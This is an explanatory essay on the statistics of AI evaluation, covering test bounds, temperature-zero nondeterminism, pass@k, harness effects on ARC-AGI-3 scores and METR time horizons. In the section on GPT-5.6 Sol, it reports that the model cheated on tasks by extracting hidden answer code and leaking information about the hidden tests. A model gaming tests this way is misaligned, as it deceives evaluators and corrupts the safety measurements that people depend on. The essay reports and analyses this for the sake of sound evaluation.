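### What a clean test can establish

If a system fails on a share p of all inputs, the chance that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p:

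p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Wang and colleagues use similar reasoning about ELF OpenGo, whose record against four leading professionals was 20 wins and no losses. That record supports a true win rate of only about 83% or more. (The rule above gives 85%, because their interval is slightly stricter.)

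Even for ordinary inputs, a failure rate of 0.1% may be far too high. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares AI with the failure rates that safety standards tolerate. For the most critical aviation software, the limit is roughly one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The least demanding aviation level that the paper lists with a definite rate allows one failure in 1,000 hours. To meet it, a system that classifies ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997%, and demonstrating that accuracy would take about 108 million tests without an error. Lohn points out that a system can be more reliable than its parts, for example if it has independent backups, so a single classifier need not always reach these levels.

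A larger problem for worst-case claims is that the bound holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker breaks this assumption by deliberately choosing inputs unlike the ones the system handles well. We can use three thousand wins in ordinary games to estimate how often KataGo loses such games, but even three million wouldn't show how often it loses to an opponent who builds a loop in every game.

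Lohn also found that the performance of deep neural networks fell only gradually as inputs became less like the training data. This is reassuring if the inputs drift for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses, as when a camera ages, but much less so if an attacker chooses them, since changing one stone was enough to alter KataGo's evaluation dramatically.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, show how far sampling can stretch when an evaluator knows several distributions in advance. The evaluator draws tests from one mixed distribution q and, to estimate the failure rate under another distribution pᵢ, gives each result z the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z). For m distributions, the number of tests needed to estimate all the rates to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most of the order of

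(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²,

where V is small if one mixture covers all of them well. An evaluator who knew about loops could therefore include them in the mixture. In 2022, nobody had a reason to.

### Errors in a small part of a large task

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on claims about every case of a rule-like task, such as addition. Suppose a program adds pairs of whole numbers below 1,048,576. Each number takes 20 bits, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible questions, or about 1.1 trillion. An evaluator wants to know how many the program gets wrong.

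The theorem covers tasks in which n bits describe each question. A function f is 1 for the questions that the model gets wrong and 0 for the rest, and C(f) is the number of errors. It makes these assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only answers and can't inspect the model. The evaluator may choose each question at random or in light of the earlier answers.
- The function f could be any function that a logic circuit with at most s components can compute, where s is at least some constant times n, and n is sufficiently large.
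- The evaluator asks at most T questions and wants an estimate of C(f) that is off by no more than M.

If T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻², no method can produce such an estimate with probability at least 2/3 for every possible f.

To prove this, Wu and colleagues toss a coin to choose between two cases. In one, the model makes no errors. In the other, it gets a block of 2M + 1 consecutive questions wrong, starting at a random place in the list of all questions. A small circuit can represent these errors because it only has to check whether a question lies between two limits. The evaluator's T questions hit the block with a probability of at most about 1/4, so at least about 3/4 of the time the evaluator sees only right answers in both cases. No estimate is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so when the questions miss the block, the evaluator is wrong at least half the time. It is therefore wrong at least about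 3/8 of the time overall, which is more than the permitted 1/3.

If 40 bits count as sufficiently large and M is 1,000, then even 137 million questions are not enough to distinguish a perfect program from one with 2,001 errors. This is consistent with the 3/n rule. After 137 million right answers to random questions, the rule puts the failure rate below about 22 in a billion, and a program with 2,001 errors is within that bound because it fails on fewer than 2 in a billion. The sampled test would correctly bound the failure rate but provide almost no evidence about whether the program ever fails. Such rare errors hardly matter to someone who picks sums at random, but they matter a lot if an opponent can find them and ask about them every time.

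The theorem is about the worst function in a very broad class, and trained models may be better behaved. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them. They also give an exception, the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if a model is known to compute some parity function, a wrong one will pass ten random tests only once in 1,024 times. An evaluator who knows that a wrong model would fail on many inputs can therefore learn a lot from a few tests.

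KataGo falls between these extremes. Its errors were rare in ordinary play, but they shared a recognisable cause, and the attacker could learn from playing weaker versions of KataGo. In the theorem's hard case, no question outside the block gives any hint of where it is. Evaluators and attackers may therefore both find real errors more easily than the theorem suggests.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to contain

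A test that finds no failures is more informative if the evaluator can also measure how close each input came to causing one. With a language model, the probability of a particular harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.4, its probability is about one in 10,000. The evaluator probably wouldn't see that answer in a few attempts, but can calculate its probability directly.

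The evaluator can then extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in the sample. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, 100 have more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, ten have more than a one-in-100,000 chance, and one has more than a one-in-10,000 chance. Such prompts become ten times rarer each time the probability threshold rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, one prompt in a million will have more than a one-in-ten chance of producing the harmful answer, and a service that receives ten million prompts should expect about ten such prompts.

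This forecast extrapolates far beyond the data, and the last step of the observed pattern rests on a single prompt. If prompts became 20 times rarer at each further step instead of 10 times rarer, the forecast would fall to about one such prompt. The calculation also covers only one exact answer, while a model could express the same harmful content in many ways.

Like the 3/n rule, the forecast assumes future prompts will come from the same source as the sample. We might be able to use the extremes of ordinary Go games to help predict how often KataGo will lose to a loop that arises by accident, but not how often it will lose to Pelrine, who creates the loop deliberately.

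## Repeating the same test on the same model

A language model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next with the same weights, wording and settings. The most obvious reason is that the sampling program picks each token partly by chance.

Suppose a test has 30 questions and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The standard deviation of its score from run to run is √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7 questions, or about 9 percentage points. More than a third of runs would score at most 40% or at least 60%, although the model's true average is 50%. With 500 questions, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points.

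Independent answers can't produce more variation than this. They often produce less, because questions that a model always solves or always fails add nothing to the variance.

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature, T. The sampling program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because the probabilities vary slightly between runs.

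The results vary because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is less precise than this, and they add up long lists of numbers for every token.

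A rounding difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example from two runs of one model on the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. At temperature zero, the first answer therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have". Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the two answers could then become quite different.

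Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of the additions to parallel hardware, where many processor cores work at once and may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the real cause. The routines that run a language model normally add in a fixed order, and repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

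According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is variation in the number of requests a server handles together. Each core can do a whole sum by itself when there are many requests, but when there are few, it is faster to split a sum between several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. A user's output therefore depends on how busy the server is, even though the server always gives the same outputs for the same set of requests.

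The lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so answers with different wording can still get the same score.

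The lab then rewrote the routines so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a trial workload with a smaller model, though the lab had not fully optimised its code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the use of the same approach in SGLang, a program for serving language models.

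Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding can change a score. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated this in BF16, in FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format) and in FP32, which uses 32 bits. These are the standard deviations across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition:

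| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write much longer answers and so have more chances to diverge. Their two most probable tokens are also often close in probability. The score in the top row varied by 9.15 points, as much as the percentage of heads would vary between sets of 30 coin tosses. But the same model's score varied by only 1.04 points on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, although nearly all its answers diverged somewhere.

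Running a model in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It was nearly as repeatable as full FP32 and used 34% less memory.

A repeatable score is useful for checking someone else's result or finding a bug, but it isn't a more accurate estimate of what the model can do. If two tokens are nearly tied at a decisive point in a solution, FP32 makes the computer pick the same one every time, but the choice is still close to arbitrary. An average over many sampled runs includes solutions that continue from each token. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs when an evaluator has the resources, and using FP32 when there will be only one run at temperature zero.

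### Ten runs of a mathematics competition

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) used ordinary sampling to run nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests, with 20 random seeds for each. They describe the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points. The top of that range must be a difference between extreme runs. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and 30 independent answers can't give a standard deviation much above 9 points. The largest in their table for that test is 8.9.

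That table, which averages ten seeds per model, includes the DeepSeek model from the top row above. The model averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Rounding at temperature zero changed its score about as much as deliberate sampling did, though neither estimate is precise enough to show which effect is larger. A single run at temperature zero may be just as noisy as a sampled one, but an evaluator can't detect that noise from one score.

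Hochlehnert and colleagues then checked whether published improvements survived repeated testing. One group had used reinforcement learning to train three models, called Open-RS, from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight model, and reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests. With ten seeds each, the original model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The largest gain is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.9. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same original, averaged 37.0%. Its gain of 8.3 points is more than three times its standard error, so some improvements are large enough to detect despite the noise in this test.

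They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. Averaging over ten seeds reduces a standard deviation of 6 points to about 2, which is still more than the lead that many papers report. More seeds would make the average more precise, but only for these 30 problems, and another year's problems might rank the models differently.

Hardware may affect a model's score even when the score is averaged over repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five clusters with different GPUs and memory, and the average scores for one Open-RS model on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of four to six points between the highest and lowest of five such averages, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

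### Coding agents that take different paths

An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools and reading the results before it decides what to do next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents vary on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported by users of open-source software. The agent edits the code, and automatic tests check whether it has fixed the problem.

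The researchers combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, one of them zero, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero show how a small difference can decide the result. The task was to add a method to part of Django, a program for building websites. The model wrote the same 93 tokens both times. In one attempt it then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

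Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more time to grow. That seems likely for individual tasks, but an agent can become much less predictable on each task without its benchmark score becoming much less stable. Even if every task became a coin toss, the score on 500 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores more stable, and it sometimes lowered them. With one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for this kind of work, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. The standard deviation was 1.0 points at both temperatures, so an evaluator who chose zero for reproducibility would have underestimated the model by 11 points without getting more consistent scores.

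A typical variation of 1.5 points is small compared with that on the mathematics tests, but developers often claim improvements of two or three points on SWE-bench. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two identical agents would therefore differ by at least two points about a third of the time, and by at least three points about one time in six.

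To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of d points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = 15.7 σ² / d²

runs of each agent, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 1.5, this gives nine runs for an improvement of two points and 36 for an improvement of one. These runs also have to be of the agents in question, because σ differs between systems and tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points, which it says is not a universal constant.

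### Memory limits that change an agent's score

Repeating a test reveals only the variation caused by conditions that change between repeats. Agents' results also depend on conditions that usually stay the same on one evaluator's computers but differ on another's. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of one such condition, the amount of memory and processing power available to the agent.

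Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, didn't match the public leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing for technical reasons, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

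The company then ran the benchmark with six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. Technical failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard whose top models are a few points apart.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise. Tripling the strict limit reduced crashes from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limit reduced crashes by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because, with plenty of memory, the agent could solve problems in ways that had been impossible before.

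For example, one task involves fitting a statistical model. Some models begin by installing a standard collection of data analysis software. Under a strict memory limit, this leaves them with no memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less. A strict limit therefore favours models that use little memory, and a generous one favours models that make good use of large tools. Both are reasonable things to test, but they are different capabilities, and the ranking of two models could depend on which capability the evaluator is testing.

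The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. The effect went in the same direction in several Claude models, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. Scores also seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, though Anthropic hasn't measured this.

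Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than three points on such benchmarks until they know that both models had the same resources. More runs can't replace this check, because if one model always has more memory than the other, even a hundred runs of each would reduce only the random noise and leave the bias from the unequal memory.

Technical problems can also change which tasks count. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

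### One success in k attempts, or k successes

Two standard measures separate the claim that a system can do a task at least once from the claim that it does it reliably. Bjarnason and colleagues use both: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

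The two measures can be far apart even for a fairly good system:

| Measure | Value if p = 0.7 | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70% | The system succeeds this often on average |
| pass@5 | 99.8% | The system can succeed if someone lets it try five times |
| pass^5 | 16.8% | The system succeeds every time in five uses |

A company that wants an agent to handle refunds without supervision needs a high pass^k. For a dangerous ability, such as writing attack software, pass@k matters more, and k should reflect how many attempts a real attacker could make.

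The claim behind pass@k also requires some way to recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic tests can run an agent five times and keep the version that works, but a patient who gets five different diagnoses from a chatbot can't tell which one is right, so a high pass@5 is little help. Guessing also inflates pass@k. A program that answers four-option questions at random has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@10 of 94%.

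To estimate these measures for a task, an evaluator runs it m times and counts the successes, c. Of all the ways to choose k of the m attempts, pass^k is the share in which every chosen attempt succeeded, and pass@k is the share in which at least one did:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With seven successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or 8.3%. Simply calculating 0.7⁵ would give 16.8%, but an evaluator who did this for many tasks would overestimate reliability on average, because lucky counts raise the fifth power by more than unlucky ones lower it.

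For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates the measures for each task and then averages them. Putting the average success rate into the simple formulas gives the wrong result, because tasks differ in difficulty. DeepSWE-preview, run with the harness it was trained with, had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent failed about half the tasks in all five attempts and solved about a sixth every time, while its results on the remaining tasks varied by chance between attempts.

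Devstral-2, a larger model, was more consistent with the simpler harness, scoring 63.5% on pass@1, 76.2% on pass@5 and 49.1% on pass^5. With the other harness at temperature zero, five attempts instead of one raised its success rate by 24.9 points, the largest gain in the study. The agent was therefore not deterministic at temperature zero, since identical attempts would have produced no gain.

A deterministic agent would have the same pass@k and pass^k for every k, since all its attempts would be identical. Even a perfect pass^k would not show that an agent could handle a different wording of the task, because repeated runs don't test that.

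These measures also indicate how much a score should vary between runs. The difference between pass@2 and pass@1 is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, so with N tasks the variance between runs should be (pass@2 − pass@1)/N. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 problems. The scores averaged 17.94%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Pass@2 was 23.89%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the six scores were probably closer together than usual by luck. The agent solved 32.67% of the problems at least once in the six runs, nearly twice its average score. A developer could accurately report either number as the share of problems the agent can solve, depending on how many attempts they allow.

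## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Changing the harness can move a score much more than chance does. In early September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ mainly in how much of its earlier work the model can still use.

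### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games on a grid. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal and, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, has to infer both by trying things out. On each turn, the harness sends the model the current frame as text and the model replies with a single action. According to ARC Prize's documentation, one of these actions can specify a point on the grid, with coordinates from 0 to 63.

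The score measures efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model that needs more actions than this loses points, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it finished. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones.

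### What each harness keeps

A language model keeps nothing from earlier turns except what the harness or the provider's server passes back to it. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness, which ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness. The harness discarded the private reasoning that the model did before each action, so on the next turn the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

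A 64 × 64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history holds at most about 42 frames. Suppose a model discovers on its tenth action that touching a red tile turns a bridge, and needs the bridge again on its sixtieth. By then, the history no longer contains the frames that showed the effect. Unless the model wrote the rule in its notes, it has to use more actions to rediscover it, which lowers its score.

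OpenAI replaced these features with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

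ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness offers the same two features. It tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, on games that it does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The technology site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning off, the model should have little private reasoning to retain, so compaction and the fuller history probably account for most of the gap in the bottom row.

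Surprisingly, Astra did better in the Standard column with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't think privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which the Standard harness keeps. Chance could also have contributed, since ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once rather than average several runs.

### What OpenAI and ARC Prize concluded

OpenAI used the higher score on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and lists the 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses that Astra ran with the two changed settings and adds that they don't specifically target this test. The other two models ran in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was only time to test Opus 5 at high effort, so its best score might have been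 higher.

The 92-point difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has two causes. Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness, and changing the harness added another 37. But this split depends on which change is counted first. If the adapter raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by the same 25 points on the unpublished games as it did on the public ones, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 33%, and the change of model would account for 67 of the 92 points. Either way, most of the improvement came from the model, and OpenAI could have made a strong claim without comparing scores from different harnesses.

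ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its provider designed for it. The foundation said it would report both scores from then on. It called Astra's result a step change but did not claim that Astra was AGI, an AI that can learn any skill a person can as efficiently as a person. One reason is that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most real problems. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not do.

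### A common harness or a tailored one

The case for a common harness is that it holds everything except the model constant. If every company used its own harness, a higher score might reflect better software around the model, and researchers couldn't tell whether training had improved. Trust is also a problem, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning state that the adapter preserves and so can't check what the model carries from one turn to the next.

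But a shared harness isn't necessarily neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. When OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings ensures fair comparisons. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a dispute over whether the harness used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, using the same harness for every model put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

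The adapter also allows a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize's policy is meant to give human and AI test-takers the same procedure. A person playing these games remembers why they made their last move, but a model in the Standard harness has that information only if it made a note. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and the claim of human parity is based on that result.

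It is harder to say how much tailoring is acceptable. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one game, Astra built a maze solver, then added modules for combat and moving patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. By the end of July, before Astra's release, a custom harness called Tycho had scored 100% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The foundation does not normally verify entries on that leaderboard.

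Harnesses built around public games may not help on other games. In an early test, a custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. OpenAI's two settings are more general than that harness, and they raised Astra's score on games OpenAI had not seen.

The adapter score is the better evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind, because a success in any harness sets a lower bound on capability. Only the Standard scores can be used to judge whether Astra is better at this than Claude Opus 5. Neither score is strong evidence of what Astra would do in a harness that nobody has tried.

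Other models soon reached similar scores. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, and it includes only the higher of GPT-6's two scores. Comparing these figures with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, further down the list, would repeat the mistake in OpenAI's table.

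### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A marking rule can change a result even more than a harness can. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, summarises a model's ability at software tasks by its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. One of METR's researchers stresses in a January post (METR, 2026) that the horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

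To estimate the horizon, METR usually has the model attempt each task about eight times, and then fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The horizon depends on how METR marks such attempts:

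| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research.

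It isn't obvious which rule is right. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, could underestimate ability because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success would be absurd for a customer who wants working software, but finding a hole in a test environment is a skill that matters to someone worried about cyberattacks. If a model cheats mainly when it can't solve a task, discarding the attempts removes failures and makes the estimate too high. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

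METR adds that the amount of cheating may depend on the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. So the horizon could change with the instructions even if the marking rule stayed the same.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

The current test has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours is an extrapolation.

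Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. In ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate on the long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The fitted curve has two unknowns, so it passes exactly through both points. It crosses 50% at about 10, 24 or 91 hours, so the scoring of three attempts can change the horizon by a factor of about nine. When the success rate is still above 50% on the longest tasks, the horizon depends on how slowly the curve is falling there, and small changes in the slope move the crossing point a long way.

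The horizon is also sensitive to statistical choices for the same reason. In March, METR (2026) reported that its fitting method had mistakenly included a penalty on β². The penalty made every curve too shallow, and for strong models a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Other choices had larger effects on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the model with the longest horizon:

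- Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of public research tasks at which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had been making the curve shallow, so a strictly better set of results produced a lower score.
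- Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the horizon too. METR's rough guess is that correcting for them would lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

Reasonable alternatives mostly stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Its horizons are good enough to distinguish a model that manages ten-minute tasks from one that manages ten-hour tasks, but not to rank two leading models whose horizons differ by a third.

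### Tests before release

Both ARC Prize and METR tested a model together with a harness and a marking rule. When c changed and the weights w stayed the same, the score S(w, p, D, c) changed by tens of points in one case and by a factor of more than 20 in the other. This is a problem for safety rules that depend on testing a model before release. Suppose a developer restricts any model that scores over 30% on a test of some dangerous ability. If changing the harness raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, whether the model was restricted would depend on which harness the developer used.

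Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that don't come from the base model "non-model gains". The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe three main sources:

- More computing at the time of use. They cite a technique that let a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.
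- Better systems around the model, such as tools, harnesses and teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.
- Restricted assets that the developer doesn't have, for example classified data or a government's specialist equipment.

They argue that a developer can't anticipate all of these before release. A new harness costs little compared with training a model, and once somebody publishes the design, anyone can copy it. Pre-release tests therefore become less informative as these gains grow, even if the tests are good.

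Astra's two scores are only a partial example of what Goemans and colleagues have in mind. OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so a competent test before release could have included them. Tycho is a closer example because outsiders built it.

They propose asking what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model is capable of. The fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss took a similar approach. They also want developers to watch public leaderboards and repeat their tests when somebody finds a better technique. Forecasting could also help, though it looks more promising for the effects of extra computing, where researchers have found regular scaling laws, than for those of new harnesses.

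One objection is that the base model still limits what any harness can achieve. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this some support, since GPT-5.6 Sol remained far behind Astra even with OpenAI's preferred settings. Goemans and colleagues accept that models still need testing, but argue that as basic ability becomes more widely available, more people can reach a dangerous result by building on it. They also want companies that build powerful systems on top of models to share responsibility for testing. That would suit Google DeepMind, where most of the authors work, but it is also reasonable, since only those companies know what their systems contain.

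### Reporting more than one score

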